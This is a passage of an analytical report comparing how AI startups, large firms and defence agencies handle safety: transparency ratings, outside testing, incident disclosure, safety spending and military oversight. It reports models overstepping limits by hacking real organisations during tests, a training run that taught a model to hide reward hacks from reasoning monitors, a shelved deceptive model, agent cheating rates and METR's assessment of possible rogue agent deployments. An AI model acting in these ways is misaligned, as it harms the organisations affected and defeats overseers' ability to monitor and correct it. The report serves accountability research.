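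Companies with similar total scores can still have different practices. Wan and colleagues calculated how often each of the 78 possible pairs of companies received the same mark on an indicator. On average, two companies of the same type matched on 61% of indicators and two companies of different types on 63%. Alibaba and DeepSeek, a large firm and a startup, matched on 88%, tied for the highest of any pair. Knowing that two developers are of the same type therefore gives almost no information about whether they disclose the same things.

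Established firms were more likely than startups to name their computing provider, usually because they owned the machines. On the other questions about computing, such as how much computing power a company used and how much energy it consumed, established firms disclosed 19% of what Wan and colleagues asked for and startups disclosed 21%. Both types disclosed little, as expected of companies whose rivals could copy them.

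### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, guarding model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each one against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The scores below are percentages.

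| Signed | Large firms | Startups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 37 | Cohere 43, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | None | 13 |

The paper lists Adobe's score as 37, but the averages it reports are consistent only with a score of 50, which the table uses.

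The ten large firms average 54 and the six startups average 53. Large firms lead by 4 points in the first group of signatories and by 9 in the second, but Apple's very low score offsets most of that lead in the overall average. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded long before the current AI boom, could be classed as either type. If it counts as a startup, the averages become 56 and 50, but type still explains less than 2% of the variance in scores.

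The date a company signed the White House commitments predicts its score better than its type does. Wang and colleagues note that the first group to sign had a little more time to publish evidence, but they think a likelier explanation is that its members' normal business already fitted the commitments better. The White House approached some of the most prominent developers first, so the signing date may reflect a company's prominence.

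Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates the companies even more sharply. The six members average 74% and the ten non-members 41%, and membership explains about 74% of the variance in scores. Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points largely for membership, because the forum lets companies share information about risks. But that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score, so it can't account for most of the gap.

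The members' success here is surprising, since they did slightly worse than other companies on the Transparency Index. The most likely reason is that the two studies measure different things. The White House commitments mostly concern tests, safeguards and policies, on which the members publish a lot. The Transparency Index also covers training data and computing power, on which smaller companies tend to be more forthcoming.

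The table compares how much type explains in the three ratings. Its last column gives the average share that random labels would explain.

| Rating | Range of large firms | Range of startups | Variance explained by type | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, 2026 | 0.87 to 2.01 | 0.33 to 2.66 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 26 to 95 | 14 to 72 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| White House commitments | 13 to 77 | 37 to 83 | Under 0.1% | 6.7% |

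The three results are based on different sets of questions, and none shows any sign of a large difference between the types. They are not independent tests, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all of them, and several of the same researchers worked on the two studies of disclosure.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

All of these ratings rely heavily on what developers publish. Wang and colleagues gave a company no point if they could not find adequate public documentation, even though the companies had promised to report publicly on only some of their actions. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for guarding model weights, but some of them may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, and a few barely develop models at all. Other companies earned points for labelling AI-generated audio and images only because they made no models that produce them.

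This method could hide a real difference between types. If startups take as much care as large firms but have nobody to document it, they would score lower than they deserve. Large firms would score higher than they deserve if decoupling is common among them, because a rating based on documents doesn't measure whether staff follow the policies.

Tests of models avoid this problem because testers can observe what a system does. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try to get around the refusals, while still answering harmless ones. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on another set of tests, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Developers of open-weight models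 did better than average on the Transparency Index, however, so a company can be relatively candid about a model that behaves badly.

But behavioural tests rate products. For practices such as incident disclosure and external review, documents are often the only evidence available.

A company's rank also depends on what is being rated. IBM has the highest score on the Transparency Index but trails OpenAI by 30 points on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored only 35 on the Transparency Index but came first of nine providers in *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard on what companies disclose about models after releasing them, and Meta came last. But the eight companies in both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index rank in a fairly similar order on each, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical orders). Both ratings may reflect the same underlying conduct, or companies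 that publish more may score higher on both.

The AI Safety Index also depends on its reviewers' priorities. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Some had strong views about the industry. David Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The panel also criticised Anthropic for its military work, although military sales are not among the four practices compared here. Reviewers who support that work might have graded the company more generously.

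Weighting the six domains differently would not make type a good predictor of a company's grade. When the published letter grades are converted to numbers, large firms lead in five domains and startups lead narrowly in preventing existential catastrophe. The widest gap is about 0.4 points, in governance and accountability, so no weighting could produce a larger one. The best and worst companies differ by more than 2 points overall. Reviewers with different priorities might still have given different grades within each domain.

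The biggest weakness of the three newer ratings for this question is that they include no defence agencies, universities or open-source collectives. Wan and colleagues deliberately excluded nonprofit and academic developers because they thought such developers' practices naturally differ from those of profit-seeking companies. That may be true, but the index can't test it without including them. The ratings can show that startups and large firms overlap, but a military laboratory could still differ greatly from both.

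*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers a score out of 42, using questions based on the EU's AI Act. The highest score, 38, went to the larger Apertus model from Swiss AI, a public research initiative. The smaller Apertus model scored 32, and the best models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 31. Swiss AI designed the larger model with the Act in mind, so its lead may be due as much to that goal as to the type of institution that built it.

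## How do companies differ in outside testing, incident disclosure and safety spending?

The ratings above mostly credit companies for what they publish. There is also evidence of what companies do, in their agreements with outside testers, their accounts of particular failures and the launches they give up. This evidence is less complete than the ratings and much of it concerns Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what some companies have done than of what is typical of either type.

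### Who tests the models, and who controls the report?

In early 2026, two startups (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two large firms (Google and Meta) accepted outside testing on the same terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write while reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that would survive strong countermeasures.

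None of the four companies could block the public report. But each could withhold its own non-public information, or leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, so the four named companies may be the ones that were content to stay. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between them, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its findings. The pilot shows that companies of both types will accept close inspection on these terms, but its results can't be used to rank them.

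There is more evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts of the company's risk assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend).

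METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, so a rating based on published documents would not have reflected them. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

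For that review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went deeper and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Reviewers with deeper access see more trade secrets, so their reports may contain less of the evidence behind their conclusions.

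METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones, and say where redactions affected them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as similar to an employee's and says the company is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives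 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The theories suggested that startups would lack the staff to deal with outside reviewers. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, so its openness is weak evidence of how a small startup would behave.

#### Government testers

Some governments have their own AI testing institutes. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its AI institute access to major new models before and after release. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people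 and organisations. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October. A tester that publishes its own findings makes it harder for a developer to stay silent. But this incident happened during the outside test, so outside testing of a dangerous model also needs precautions.

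Google's practice changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, it published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. Google was a large firm throughout, so its institutional type can't explain the change.

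#### From testing to auditing

Most outside assessments still use only public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer does share private information, it usually negotiates a one-off contract whose terms few outsiders see, and it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these arrangements with audits, in which independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access and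 relies less on the company's own statements. The top two aren't yet feasible, and at the highest level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. These recommendations depend on how close a developer is to the state of the art and don't distinguish between startups and large firms.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that current reviewers could do this job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties might affect how harshly METR words a finding, although its October review was fairly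 harsh.

Even a fully independent auditor would struggle to assess whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring this. Companies also don't usually make claims about risk precise enough to verify. Until that changes, an audit of this risk will depend heavily on the auditor's judgement, and Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public.

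### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 resulting frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Type | Scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
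| Large firm | Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18, Amazon 18, Nvidia 16, Naver 10 | 17 |
| Startup | Anthropic 34, OpenAI 33, xAI 16, Magic 11, Cohere 8 | 20 |

The table leaves out G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that scored 24, because it is hard to classify and because SaferAI, which conducted the study, helped write G42's framework.

Startups average three points more than large firms, but company type explains only 4% of the variance in scores, less than the 10% that random labels would explain on average. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the startups' average falls to 12. Scores vary much less among the large firms than among the startups.

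Judging by their frameworks, older companies don't have better rules about who makes decisions and who checks them. The large firms scored between 12 and 25 on governance, and the startups between 7 and 49. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A large firm may well have auditors that its AI framework doesn't mention, but outsiders can't tell whether those auditors have any say over AI.

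Companies have also copied less from each other than one might expect from the theory of isomorphism. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54, three times the median.

Large firms are more likely than startups to have published a framework at all. Stelling and colleagues name six developers that had promised a framework and not published one. Five are startups (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) and the sixth is a research institute. Half of the ten startups in the study had broken the promise, compared with none of the six large firms. That fits the idea that new organisations lack routines. However, IBM and Samsung also signed in Seoul and are not among the six large firms or the six developers without a framework, so the large firms' record may not be perfect.

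Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results. Companies can change their frameworks too. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored.

### Which failures do companies disclose?

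Google disclosed a training mistake in October 2026. Developers may penalise models for "reward hacking", which means using a shortcut to get a high score without properly doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The model did not mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the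 start.

The penalty had mostly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts in its written reasoning, which is dangerous because developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Google cited the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure is useful to other developers, but Google risked little by making it, because the run was small and not part of any production model.

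Anthropic disclosed a related mistake in its August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's admissions include exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At least on the handling of models' reasoning, a large firm and a startup have both disclosed much the same error.

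OpenAI's best-known recent disclosure concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model that it shelved before a planned October release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, gave a general reason, saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The public learned the specific problems from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

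Outsiders also provided much of the detail about a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that involved OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published a technical report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and included little about the company's decisions or safety culture. Mowshowitz thought a separate account by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was far more revealing. METR's president later discussed the incident in testimony to the US Senate, alongside similar problems across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

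#### Why a longer list may be a good sign

The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many happen, how many it detects and how many of those it reports. For example, a company that has 40 incidents, detects four and reports two would disclose fewer than a company that has 10, detects eight and reports all eight.

Incident disclosure depends on detection, as Anthropic's record shows. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that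 the scan had missed.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its public count of incidents rose from three to four because staff looked harder, not because its models had become more dangerous. The fourth incident dated from January, and a company that had never searched its transcripts would have had no incidents to report.

The theories predicted that startups would disclose few incidents, partly because bad news might frighten investors, but Anthropic made these disclosures in the months before it sold shares to the public. Some of its openness may not be voluntary, since a few laws now require incident reports and companies that sell shares must warn investors about risks. But Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts, which neither obligation would require.

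### What do companies spend on safety?

Anthropic has published one of the few recent figures on how much computing power a company uses for safety work. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

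Google (2025) put its research output on AI responsibility and safety at more than 300 papers. The same document mentions $120 million for AI education and training around the world, which isn't safety investment in the sense used here.

A share of one week's computing can't be converted into a number of papers, and each figure is hard to interpret on its own. "Responsibility" covers much more than preventing accidents. Training a model to follow instructions may count as safety work, but it also improves the product, so a company would do much of it anyway. Percentages also don't show how much computing a company has. A company that uses 6% of its million chips for safety uses 60,000, while one that uses 20% of its 100,000 uses 20,000.

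A pledge can look larger than it is, depending on the baseline. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI over the next four years. As the company acquired more chips, that amount became a much smaller share of its total.

Counts of safety staff have a similar weakness, which could bias a comparison between types of institution. An engineer who builds filters against misuse might belong to a safety team at a startup but to a security or product team at a large firm. The large firm would then appear to employ fewer safety staff, even if both companies did the same work.

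Delays are easier to recognise. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving the earlier model seems to have left it without a new flagship for roughly a month. That is a sacrifice in a fast-moving market, and according to the theories a startup would avoid it.

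These companies may accept only limited delay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By the same account, the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But a filing is written for investors and may understate what the company would do.

#### Moonshot's missing data

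Moonshot, a Chinese startup, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new model is still much better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%, but Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

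Removing the data makes particular sense for an open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights in November, so users can try to strip out safeguards added later. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it can leave hacking skills in a model and restrict their use with safeguards, which it can turn off for a tester such as AISI. Both companies are startups, but their different ways of releasing models affect which precautions are worth paying for.

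### Do better practices produce better behaviour?

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on a task, across 25 scenarios. The table shows the three lowest rates among major American developers' newest models and the two worst results.

| Model | Developer | Type | Runs with cheating |
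|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Startup | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Startup | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Large firm | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Large firm, startup until 2026 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Large firm | 62.8% |

The startups appear far ahead, but the two Google models differ by 55 percentage points, slightly more than the 50-point gap between OpenAI's model and SpaceXAI's. Google would rank close to Anthropic if judged by Gemini 4 Neon, but last if judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

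Model age may explain part of this. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also singled out the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic as far less likely to cheat, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation than Neon. Google also uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models, and a company may put more effort into how its flagship behaves than into how a cheaper model does, even though many people use the cheaper one.

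These results match the companies' practices only loosely. Anthropic has given outside reviewers unusually deep access, yet its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI's low rate came after it had shelved a model over its behaviour. The delay may have helped, but a fair test of that would need the shelved model's score on the same scenarios. The scores may also overstate how safe some models are. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

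## How do defence agencies and other state bodies handle AI safety?

Most ratings of AI developers leave out defence agencies. The theories predicted that these agencies would be very secretive, accept little outside review and disclose few incidents. Most of the public evidence about them comes from the United States and concerns an agency that uses frontier AI but probably doesn't train it. It is therefore a better guide to how a military handles models built by others than to how it would handle its own.

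### Buying, adapting and building

There is no public evidence that any defence agency trains its own frontier model. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gets its models from companies. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That December, it opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy AI on the department's classified networks.

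The companies adapt their models for this work. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil in August 2026, more than six months after OpenAI announced the plan in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The military version runs separately from the commercial one to protect sensitive information. A former official who took part in testing for such deployments called the preparation "arduous", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

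According to The Decoder, the department also plans to train copies of company models on classified data, in secure data centres that the companies' staff could rarely enter. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a company's published safety tests might no longer apply to the model in use. The company's staff, who know the model best, couldn't easily check whether the results still held.

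In March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates, which suggests the department plans to host existing models rather than build its own. According to Air University, it also intends to seek its own computing power on military bases, which would make training a model easier. A secret frontier model may already exist somewhere, but it would need a vast number of chips and many scarce specialists, which are hard to hide.

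### Civilian state laboratories

Some governments train models through civilian laboratories. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the open-weight InternLM models, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government body, builds the open-weight Falcon models.

The two laboratories differ on safety frameworks. The Shanghai laboratory published one in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The Technology Innovation Institute promised one at the Seoul summit but still had none when researchers compared the resulting frameworks. State backing doesn't seem to determine whether a laboratory adopts even this fairly basic practice, though two laboratories are a very small sample.

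The US Energy Department's national laboratories train AI for science. Argonne National Laboratory has a project called AuroraGPT. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to train scientific models on the laboratories' data. Neither project has publicly produced a rival to the companies' general-purpose models.

### What military customers ask of companies

Several leading developers used to refuse military work. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). Google then pledged not to build AI for weapons.

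Four companies have since dropped or loosened these bans. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies that June, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four, along with xAI and Mistral, were seeking defence partnerships by 2026. Two of the four that changed their policies are startups and two are large firms, so the type of institution doesn't help explain the change.

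#### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic kept two limits on the military's use of its model Claude, barring lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It also reports that Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

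Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access.

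President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called limits stricter than the law undemocratic, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Courts have disagreed about who was right. In August, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic has asked the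 full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement is about what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the military has deployed. The company has no technical way to enforce its two limits, since they exist only in the contract. But a model can refuse a task because of how its maker trained it, and a US health agency had encountered such refusals with the commercial version of Claude. To a commander, an unexpected refusal is a safety problem, while Anthropic was more worried about a model that makes lethal mistakes.

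#### How the customer changes the supplier

Defence work can make a company more secure. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance. But the same work leaves the company less able to notice misuse. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity. The government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

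Customers may also want a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document with a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that OpenAI never agreed to this wording. Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons, so a lower refusal rate isn't necessarily reckless, but it does remove a precaution that the developer chose for other users.

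Other suppliers can see the cost of refusing the department's terms. Anthropic says that the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of its concerns, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), yet both companies signed the classified agreements in May. Michael also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). With several suppliers, the department can more easily drop one that insists on limits. Such pressure could make suppliers more alike, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts, but it would do so by discouraging limits that serve as a precaution.

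### What the Pentagon keeps secret

The Pentagon publishes its AI strategy and its policy on autonomous weapons, but outsiders struggle to learn how it applies them. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain the AI contracts, and many of the more than 400 pages it received were heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The government's lawyer confirmed that the document containing the request for minimal refusals was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

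In 2025, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts. The office did not fully answer. There is a good reason to classify which model runs on which system, since an enemy could exploit that information, but it is a much weaker reason for not saying whether anyone had tested the models.

### Who tests military AI?

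The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version requires realistic testing. Most such weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases.

A language model that suggests targets to an officer would usually not need the senior review, because a person still decides whether to attack. Hegseth has assured a senator that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. But people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, which researchers call automation bias. A specialist in automation bias told Scientific American that replacing Claude could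 temporarily make the problem slightly worse, because staff would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. By September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude.

The directive is department policy, not law. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In principle, the board might be able to waive the senior review.

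Language models go through a different process. Before the military used a new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies tested it without Anthropic's supervision. This is external review of Anthropic, but for the department it is closer to self-oversight, in which the body that runs a hazardous activity also judges its safety.

A more independent check should come from the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 and whose director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The cuts came shortly before the department began using frontier AI much more widely.

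Britain's Ministry of Defence also largely oversees itself. Its 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes designated senior officers responsible for AI risks in their parts of the ministry. The civilian AI Security Institute doesn't regulate the armed forces. Much less is public about how the Chinese military handles AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, US officials allege that leading Chinese AI companies have ties to the military, and Alibaba and Z.ai deny this.

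#### Does a military have more time to be careful?

The Pentagon has no investors to satisfy, so it could accept long delays in adopting AI, but it doesn't seem to want them. Hegseth has called barriers in testing and evaluation "operational risks", according to Air University. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

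Getting ChatGPT ready for use took months, perhaps because, unlike Gemini, it wasn't already on the platform. Much of that time was spent on protecting data, and that work wouldn't necessarily show whether the model gives dangerous advice. Some officials also fear that the US will lose its lead over China, which can push agencies to hurry just as competition pushes companies.

### Why a clean record would mean little

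US military units must report accidents that kill people or do expensive damage, whatever the cause. The armed services run the investigations and keep parts of them confidential so that witnesses will speak freely. Congress also requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Defense Department approves and deploys. Neither requirement would reliably reveal errors that don't lead to an obvious accident, such as a language model misreading an intelligence report.

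Suppliers can't fill this gap because they can't see how the military uses their models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited a reported link between Anthropic and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Anthropic can't view the military's prompts, so it could not establish from its own records whether Claude played any part. Answering that would require the military's records, which outsiders don't have.

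An absence of reported incidents is therefore not good evidence of safety. Suppose each of an agency's AI accidents has a one in 20 chance of becoming public. If the agency has ten accidents, there is about a 60% chance that the public hears of none. If each accident had a one in two chance of becoming public, that figure would fall to about one in a thousand, and a clean record would be reassuring.

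Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether its classified tests are stricter or weaker than a company's, and its accident rate can't be compared with a company's. The evidence fits the predictions that defence agencies would be highly secretive and disclose little to the public, but it can't show whether a frontier model would be more or less dangerous under military control.

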